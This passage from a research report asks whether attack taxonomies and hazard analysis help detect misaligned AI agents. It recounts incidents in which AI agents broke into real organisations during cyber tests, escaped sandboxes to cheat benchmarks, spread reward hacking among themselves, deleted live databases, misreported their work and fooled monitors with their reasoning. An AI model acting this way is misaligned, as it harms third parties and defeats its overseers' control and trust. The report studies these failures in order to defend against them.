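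| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which 15 outside systems installed | Supply Chain Compromise | Initial Access |
| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials from one of those systems, which belonged to a security company | Unsecured Credentials | Credential Access |
| 1456–1560 | Used them to get into the company's live database | Valid Accounts | Initial Access |
| 1685–1881 | Prepared another malicious package until the session timed out | Develop Capabilities | Resource Development |

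For the security company, this is a good description of the attack because it shows which credentials to replace, which database to check, and how the intruder got in. The company would need to take the same steps if a criminal, or a group using an AI agent as GTG-1002 did, had uploaded the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour without information about who had made it or why.

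Better detection of this ordinary kind could have helped some victims. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected by the incidents it then knew about, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### What the labels leave out

Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning before each action. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet." It then wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as part of the exercise.

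Anthropic ran several experiments to find out how the model had reached this conclusion. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received, without the rest of the conversation. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

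The researchers also replayed the run from action 67, when the agent was about to commit to its plan, and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

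These results changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5 had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favored continuing. Both explanations cover the same actions, so the ATT&CK labels would be the same, but the remedies differ. An operational failure calls for a properly isolated test environment, while recklessness also calls for changes to the model's training.

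How much the model "knew" is still uncertain. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the results, and its attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence.

ATT&CK leaves out what human intruders believe, too. This rarely matters to defenders, who can't retrain a human intruder. But an agent's developer can retrain the agent, so information about what it believed is useful.

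### Testing the four assumptions

The agent's short-term goals fit ATT&CK's tactics well, since it tried to obtain credentials and accounts. But its final goal was to find the flag, as Anthropic had asked, and Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The tactics still work if "adversary" just means whoever carries out the actions, but an analyst who assumes the adversary is hostile may look for a motive that doesn't exist.

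Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents, so a detection rule for cleared logs would not have exposed these agents. Some misaligned agents do try to conceal what they did. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code and used fake accounts to urge a developer to add it to a project. It then claimed that the code was an innocent mistake, Semafor reports. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the testers weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

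The evaluator METR keeps a public chart, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It rates each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what the agent did to avoid detection. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent did both. These ratings record differences in intent that ATT&CK's labels don't capture, but whoever assigns them has to judge what the agent knew.

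Attack stages assume that the attacker enters from outside, but whether that is true depends on whose network is being defended. Mythos 5 entered the security company's database from outside. In Anthropic's test environment, it was already inside, with permission to run commands, and it left through a connection that should have been closed. A defender looking only for break-ins would have missed this. The operator's problem is closer to insider risk, in which the person or system doing the harm already has authorized access.

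The incidents had many steps, but the harmful plan could appear very late. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target, a fictional company, without finding the flag. At action 1816, it began to find a real company with nearly the same name. By action 1861, it had downloaded the email addresses of all the real company's users, and about 50 actions later it deleted a user account.

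The other two incidents began when the agent lost access to its target. An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the agent searched for it and ended up attacking strangers' systems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. It tried to quit the exercise, but the quit command didn't work, and seven later attempts to quit also failed. It then broke into a third party's machine.

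Mapping these incidents to attack stages would show a progression from scanning to stolen data, but leave out the obstacle that triggered it. That obstacle matters for prevention. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the agent quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

ATT&CK labels have never shown whether an action was authorized. In MITRE's early exercises, the red team had its employer's approval to use the same techniques as real intruders. Opus 4.7 had permission to attack the machine in its exercise but not the real company, yet both attacks could carry the same labels.

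The agent's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the target was real. It engaged with the company's system in about 69% of replays of the incident. Adding a record showing a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access stopped the engagement completely.

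### Incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search looks more like a conventional intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. An analyst could easily assign attack stages to the escape and the break-in, although no outsider directed them.

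Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had noticed agents taking unexpected actions and leaving their test environments as early as May. Better stage labels might have made these warning signs easier to interpret, but someone would still have had to stop the tests.

Meta's model Muse Spark exploited a flaw in another company's system. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, an outside testing company, had accidentally given the model internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, according to Willison (2026). Irregular had also built the environment for Anthropic's tests. The incidents show that models from several developers will attack real systems when a test allows it, but they are poor evidence of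 how often this would happen elsewhere because Irregular was involved in all of them.

OpenAI's incident also involved many agents at once. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. Unlike agents infected with promptware, these agents were sharing their own ideas, so defenders had no attacker's text to trace.

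Misconduct can spread among agents even without instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

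Catching the first cheat didn't reliably prevent more. In one experiment, 34% of the agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat. This is a problem for the kill-chain argument, in which blocking a step ends that attempt. Other agents can still learn how to cheat from a blocked cheat, so the operator may also have to remove it from the agents' shared records.

### Misconduct in a single step

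Break-ins lasting thousands of actions are an extreme form of agent misconduct. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

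| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal reports, for example, that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for such uncertainty to explain.

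In one of the scenarios, an agent was assigned to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. ATT&CK labels a deletion by its purpose, either hiding or Impact. Neither fits here, because the agent was presumably only trying to do its task.

Even if an analyst classified the deletion as Impact, there would be no earlier stages to link it to. Suppose a detector like HOLMES gave the deletion the highest severity, 10, at the sixth of its seven stages and found nothing at the others. The score would be 10^1.6, or about 40, far below the 338 that harmless activity reached in HOLMES's tests. HOLMES might not count the deletion at all, because no break-in came before it.

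A simple check before the deletion, such as asking whether another team is using the file, would be more useful. The operator could also keep backups or choose a model that cheats less, and none of these measures requires a list of attack stages.

Stage labels are more useful for cheating that involves attack techniques. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, some models in those tests attacked unrelated systems or gave themselves higher privileges. An ordinary detection rule for privilege escalation could catch the latter without anyone having to decide whether the agent was cheating. Asking the agent would be less reliable, since the models failed to acknowledge their cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when users challenged them.

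User reports give a rough idea of how much misconduct resembles an intrusion. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into categories:

| Category | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorized access | 6.6% |
| Credential misuse | 1.4% |
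| Hidden backdoors | 0.4% |

The last four categories have obvious counterparts in ATT&CK. Together they cover at most 26% of the reports, and probably less, because one report can fall into several categories. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about some problems than others. Still, a defender who relied on ATT&CK would probably have no suitable label for much of what users complain about. The classifier rated about 79% of all the reports as causing no damage or a recoverable loss, so many of those complaints are minor.

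### Telling misconduct from assigned work

A company whose network is under attack can treat every intruder alike, but an agent's operator has to distinguish misconduct from assigned work that may involve the same techniques. Anthropic tested how well its existing monitors would have made this distinction in three of its four incidents.

Its cyber classifiers, which stop users from misusing Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three runs almost immediately because the instructions described an attack. When the researchers scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, including many from before the agent reached the internet. They correctly recognized hacking, but the tests required it, so using the classifiers would have prevented the incidents only by blocking the tests.

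Another monitor checks each action Claude Code is about to take when it works without asking for approval. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests the research model's run looked like a normal exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

A third monitor reads the record of a run afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports judging an agent by its actions alone, as ATT&CK does. But in the research model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the commands or their results, and detected the harm only because the agent wrote about it. An operator therefore can't rely on either source alone.

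Anthropic has since built monitors that stop a run if an agent tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reports that they reliably catch the behavior seen in these incidents. The operator only has to define the boundary in advance, without identifying the agent's motive or attack stage.

Telling the agent about the boundary is less dependable. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope just before a harmful action, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When they placed the same reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%.

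## What do threat lists and hazard methods built for misaligned agents add?

Some newer threat lists name problems that ATT&CK leaves out, such as an agent that exceeds its authority without any attacker. Hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, is more useful for prevention because it shows which permissions and safeguards to change. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which either improved detection of misaligned behavior.

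### The agent as an insider

Anthropic compared misaligned agents to human insiders in 2025, when it knew of no such case outside simulations. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues apply the comparison to the U.S. government. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

Pistillo and colleagues start from the government's definition of insider risk, which requires authorized access and harm to national security. The harm can be unintentional, so an employee who leaks a file by mistake counts. AI models now have authorized access, since they run on classified networks and the military's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. The evidence that they would misuse it comes mostly from simulations, in which models have sabotaged work, leaked information and lied to their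 overseers. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way in real use.

Most of the government's insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model. The memo recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if it evades both. The gap in the rules is worth closing even if models rarely misbehave, because if everyone with access to secret files must be monitored, there is no good reason to exempt software with the same access. It is harder to say how much protection this would give, because there is little evidence on how well insider-risk programs work for people.

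The U.S. Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, started its insider-threat program in 2014. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by GAO, the U.S. Congress's auditor, found that the program still lacked seven required measures more than eight years later. By 2026, the department had carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations. In an older review of the Defense Department's program, GAO found too little documentation to show whether the department's defenses against insiders were adequate.

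These audits checked whether the required measures were in place, not how many insiders those measures caught. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), published by INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and agencies, concludes that "magic metrics" for such programs do not exist.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a list of insider techniques drawn from the case files of organizations in several industries. It contains 47 techniques and 29 sub-techniques (Sundar, 2024). The list covers only what insiders did, not their motives, which makes it easier to apply to an agent because nobody has to decide what the agent wanted. But it includes only insiders who were caught, and the center still asks users to help validate it. The center reports no measurements of whether the list improves detection.

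The best test results come from a system that doesn't use a technique list. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Google has used since 2018 to detect employees who misuse their access. The software learns which documents, databases and internal websites people usually open, given their role, team and contacts, and flags access that doesn't fit. When the researchers mixed simulated insider attacks into Google's real activity, it found attackers with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. They accept that tuning it to raise so few false alarms means it will miss more attacks.

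### Where the analogy fails

An investigator can check the past jobs, finances and references of a person who applies for a security clearance. For an agent, which has no employment history, the closest substitute is its model's record in tests, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

Testing can expose some misaligned agents, since the agents that broke into real organizations in 2026 did so during tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect what it calls an agentic insider threat, but this follows from its definition, which includes only agents that behave well when tested.

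Comparing an agent with its peers is also risky when they are all copies of one model. Facade ignores an unusual action if enough people in similar positions did something similar at about the same time. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe because corrupting several employees should be much harder than corrupting one. Suppose a company extended Facade to agents and had ten copies of one model working in its accounts department. If the same misunderstanding led all ten to open salary records they didn't need, Facade might ignore this as if they had a shared business reason.

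Simulations suggest that copies of a model can fail in the same way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that one model took unauthorized action in 19 of 20 runs of the same scenario. They had searched for scenarios that provoke such failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

Operators also have to respond differently to a misaligned agent than employers do to a dishonest employee. An employer can dismiss that employee and keep the rest, but an operator who finds a fault in one agent has to assume that every copy has it. However, the operator can rerun the situation with small changes to find out what caused the behavior, as Anthropic did after the PyPI incident.

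### Cisco's category for agents that go wrong on their own

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published a taxonomy of AI risks in December 2025. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS and similar lists each cover only part of the problem. The second version followed nine months later. It adds a category called Agentic Autonomy Failures, which Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* divides into three techniques:

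- **Excessive Agency:** the agent acts beyond its authority, for example by skipping an approval.
- **Goal Drift:** the agent adds work nobody authorized, or gradually replaces its assigned goal with another.
- **Reward Hacking:** the agent cheats in order to look successful.

The three have eight subtechniques in total and no fixed order. Investigators distinguish them from attacks by whether they can identify an outside instruction. If a web page or a poisoned document gave the agent its new goal, Cisco files the case under Goal Hijacking instead. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. But investigators can apply it only if they have a full record of what the agent read, since an injected instruction they missed would look like drift.

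Cisco also merged prompt injection and jailbreaking, which the promptware kill chain treats as separate stages. It found that researchers would often disagree about which label fit a difficult case, and that overlapping labels make detectors less reliable.

To make labeling more consistent, Cisco wrote detailed definitions for a language model to apply to an agent's whole run. The definitions distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself from one that continues until a user steps in. If someone fully restores deleted data, the case may lose its harm label, but the unauthorized action stays on record. Cisco doesn't report how consistently models apply these definitions or how much misconduct they detect.

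The category rests partly on real incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly said the deletion couldn't be reversed. Fortune (2025) reports that the user recovered the data manually and Replit later separated its development databases from live ones. Cisco classifies the incident as Excessive Agency, and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a combination of Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency. Cisco's announcement gives no incident for Goal Drift.

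Cisco presents the taxonomy alongside AI Defense, a product it sells. Its product page, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, describes the taxonomy as organized by the attacker's objective, which doesn't suit a category defined by having no attacker.

### ATX-1

AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) starts from the difference between what an agent can do and what it may do. An agent with access to an email account can delete messages, for example, even if nobody has authorized it to. ATX-1 borrows the word "tactic" from ATT&CK but uses it for a type of failure instead of a goal:

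| Tactic | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Authority Boundary Violation | The agent follows someone who lacks authority, or exceeds its own |
| Disproportionate Execution | It does far more damage than the task could justify |
| Resource Exhaustion | It uses computing power or storage without limit |
| Unauthorized Disclosure | It gives information to the wrong people |
| Identity and Authority Confusion | It mistakes who is giving an instruction |
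| Governance State Corruption | Someone, possibly the agent, changes its rules without permission |
| Cross-Agent Propagation | Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another |
| False Completion Reporting | It reports work as done when it isn't |
| Provider Constraint Opacity | A limit set by the model's provider makes a task fail without notice |
| Act Beyond Governance Interpretation | The software that approves actions misjudges what an action will do |

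The tactics have no order. Some describe misconduct, while others are weaknesses in the surrounding system, much as in OWASP's list.

The first nine tactics in ATX-1 come from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which describes 11 cases from a two-week study in which 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, files and a command line. The tenth tactic comes from AEGIS's tests of its own add-on for Claude Code. ATX-1 is therefore based on experiments, most of them from one study.

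According to AEGIS, the failures in ATX-1 involve no external adversary, but the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes acted as attackers. In one case, as AEGIS describes it, a false claim of authority in a prompt got an agent to send mass messages. Cisco would presumably call that Goal Hijacking. An operator who treated it as misalignment might retrain the model when checking the sender's identity would have been enough. Other ATX-1 categories, such as False Completion Reporting, don't depend on an outsider.

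The catalog also gives a total of 29 techniques, but the two groups it describes add up to 24. AEGIS recommends countermeasures from its own protocol for each technique, so it has an interest in how people define the problem.

Two other schemes stay closer to ATT&CK. A matrix posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 sorts the ways an agent might escape its developer's control into six tactics, roughly in order of escalation. It draws partly on published tests and partly on conjecture. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind adapted ATT&CK to its own agents and used the result to classify suspicious events from a million coding tasks. Most of these events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness.

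### Hazard analysis without an adversary

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding out how a system could become unsafe even if all its parts work as designed. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and the car industry. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains its four steps:

1. List the losses that the people affected can't accept, and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough.
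2. Map who or what can give commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe. It may be missing when needed, harmful when given, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and what would prevent it.

An analyst can do all of this without deciding whether the agent is compromised, misaligned or simply mistaken.

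#### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The data was stored with the cloud provider Railway. Crane, PocketOS's founder, says the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, in a file. Crane says the company had created the token for managing internet domains, but it also allowed deletion of data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says users had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on the provider's website. The agent instead used Railway's API, the interface for other software, where deletions took effect immediately. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live database, so the command deleted both. Railway later recovered the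 data.

An STPA of this system might start with the loss of the rental companies' bookings and customer records. The hazard is that one command can permanently destroy both the live data and the backups. PocketOS directs the agent, the agent can send commands to Railway's API, and the API controls the storage. The analyst then examines the command to delete a volume:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
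|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Data that a customer asked PocketOS to erase stays online |
| Harmful when given | The agent deletes a volume that holds live data |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes an old volume before anyone has copied its contents |
| Wrong duration | Hardly applies to a single command |

The second row describes what happened. The agent could give that command because it could read the file containing the token, and the token had broader permissions than its purpose required. The deletion was hard to undo because the API carried it out without delay and the backups were stored with the data. Each of these causes suggests a rule. For instance, a token for managing domains shouldn't be able to delete data, and no deletion should become final immediately.

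Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company is also reconsidering what tokens may do. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that Crane, too, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hazard existed before the agent acted, and an employee's mistake or a faulty script could have caused the same loss.

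The threat lists would record the case differently. These labels are one reasonable reading of their definitions:

| Scheme | What it would record |
|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Unsecured Credentials, then Data Destruction |
| Cisco | Excessive Agency |
| ATX-1 | Irreversible Collateral Action, a technique under Disproportionate Execution |
| STPA | Deleting a volume is unsafe when it holds live data and nobody can reverse the deletion |

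The ATT&CK labels would help a defender find other exposed tokens. A detection rule for either technique might have raised an alert, but nobody could have responded within nine seconds. Cisco's and ATX-1's labels correctly classify the agent's action as something it shouldn't have done. Only the STPA entry includes the conditions that made the deletion so harmful, which are the conditions a company can change.

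#### What STPA can and can't promise

The right rules are easy to find after an accident, but there is limited evidence that STPA can find them in advance. The most concrete example Mylius gives comes from ordinary software. Two Google engineers spent five months applying STPA part-time to one of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the pilot didn't involve AI agents.

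*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how the results of an STPA could become rules that software enforces. In its example, there is no attacker and every tool works correctly. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and a calendar agent moves the meeting and tells the other participants why, which reveals the user's illness.

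The researchers derive two rules from this hazard. An email must not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient, and each participant must get one email for every change to an event. Software outside the agent checks each tool call. It blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking the user, and asks the user about the rest.

The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for violations of a stated requirement. Alloy quickly found a way for private data to leak when the model lacked the rules. Once the rules were included, it found no leaks within the limits of the search, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. This result doesn't prove that a working product would prevent leaks, since its software could enforce the first rule only if the data carried correct privacy labels.

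Doshi and colleagues also limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. An analysis can miss commands that nobody knows the agent can give. If the engineers at PocketOS had listed only the domain token's intended uses, they would have left out the deletion.

Large systems have many commands to check. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of this work, which would reduce the human effort STPA requires but create new risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs such analyses, and finds hazards such as a misleading system description that influences the result or a report sent out with unresolved errors.

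### Has any of this improved detection?

The closest thing to a measured trial concerns attacks on agents, not misalignment. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Uber has used for more than ten months. It records users' requests, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, which EDR software doesn't capture. One language model screens each session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones. The second model can inspect a tool's source code, consult company policies, or look up known attack tactics and techniques.

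The researchers tested the detector on 302 tasks, of which 42 were malicious, and then removed one source of information at a time:

| Version | Share of attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Full system | 66.7% |
| Without the lookup of known attacks | 58.5% |
| Without source code inspection | 57.1% |
| Without company policies | 67.5% |

The list of attacks therefore seems to have helped, but the difference is only three or four attacks. The lookup also contains advice on detecting particular attacks, including ones that the researchers' own software found, so the gain may come from these examples rather than from sorting attacks into tactics.

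Some of the 42 tasks involve an agent breaking company policy without malice, which comes closer to misalignment. Li and colleagues don't report these separately. The detector did worst on the Permission Abuse category, where it caught one of five cases, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

In daily use at Uber, 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false alarms. The most common real problem was the accidental exposure of passwords and access tokens. A simple text filter now looks for these before a prompt leaves the employee's computer, and 206 of the 212 items it flagged were real.

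None of the lists built for misaligned agents has comparable results. Google DeepMind says it measures the share of misaligned behavior its monitors catch, but Shah and Flynn give no figure. They describe using the taxonomy to classify events the monitor had already flagged, so even a high catch rate wouldn't show that the taxonomy helped find them.

As with attack stages, a fair trial would run the same monitor with and without one of these lists, on incidents that the list's designers hadn't seen. The researchers would also have to report false alarms separately, because an F1 score doesn't show how many innocent people a monitor flags. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models detect human insiders in a fictional company's records. Two models had the same F1 score of 0.80, but one wrongly flagged about 2% of innocent employees and the other 81%.
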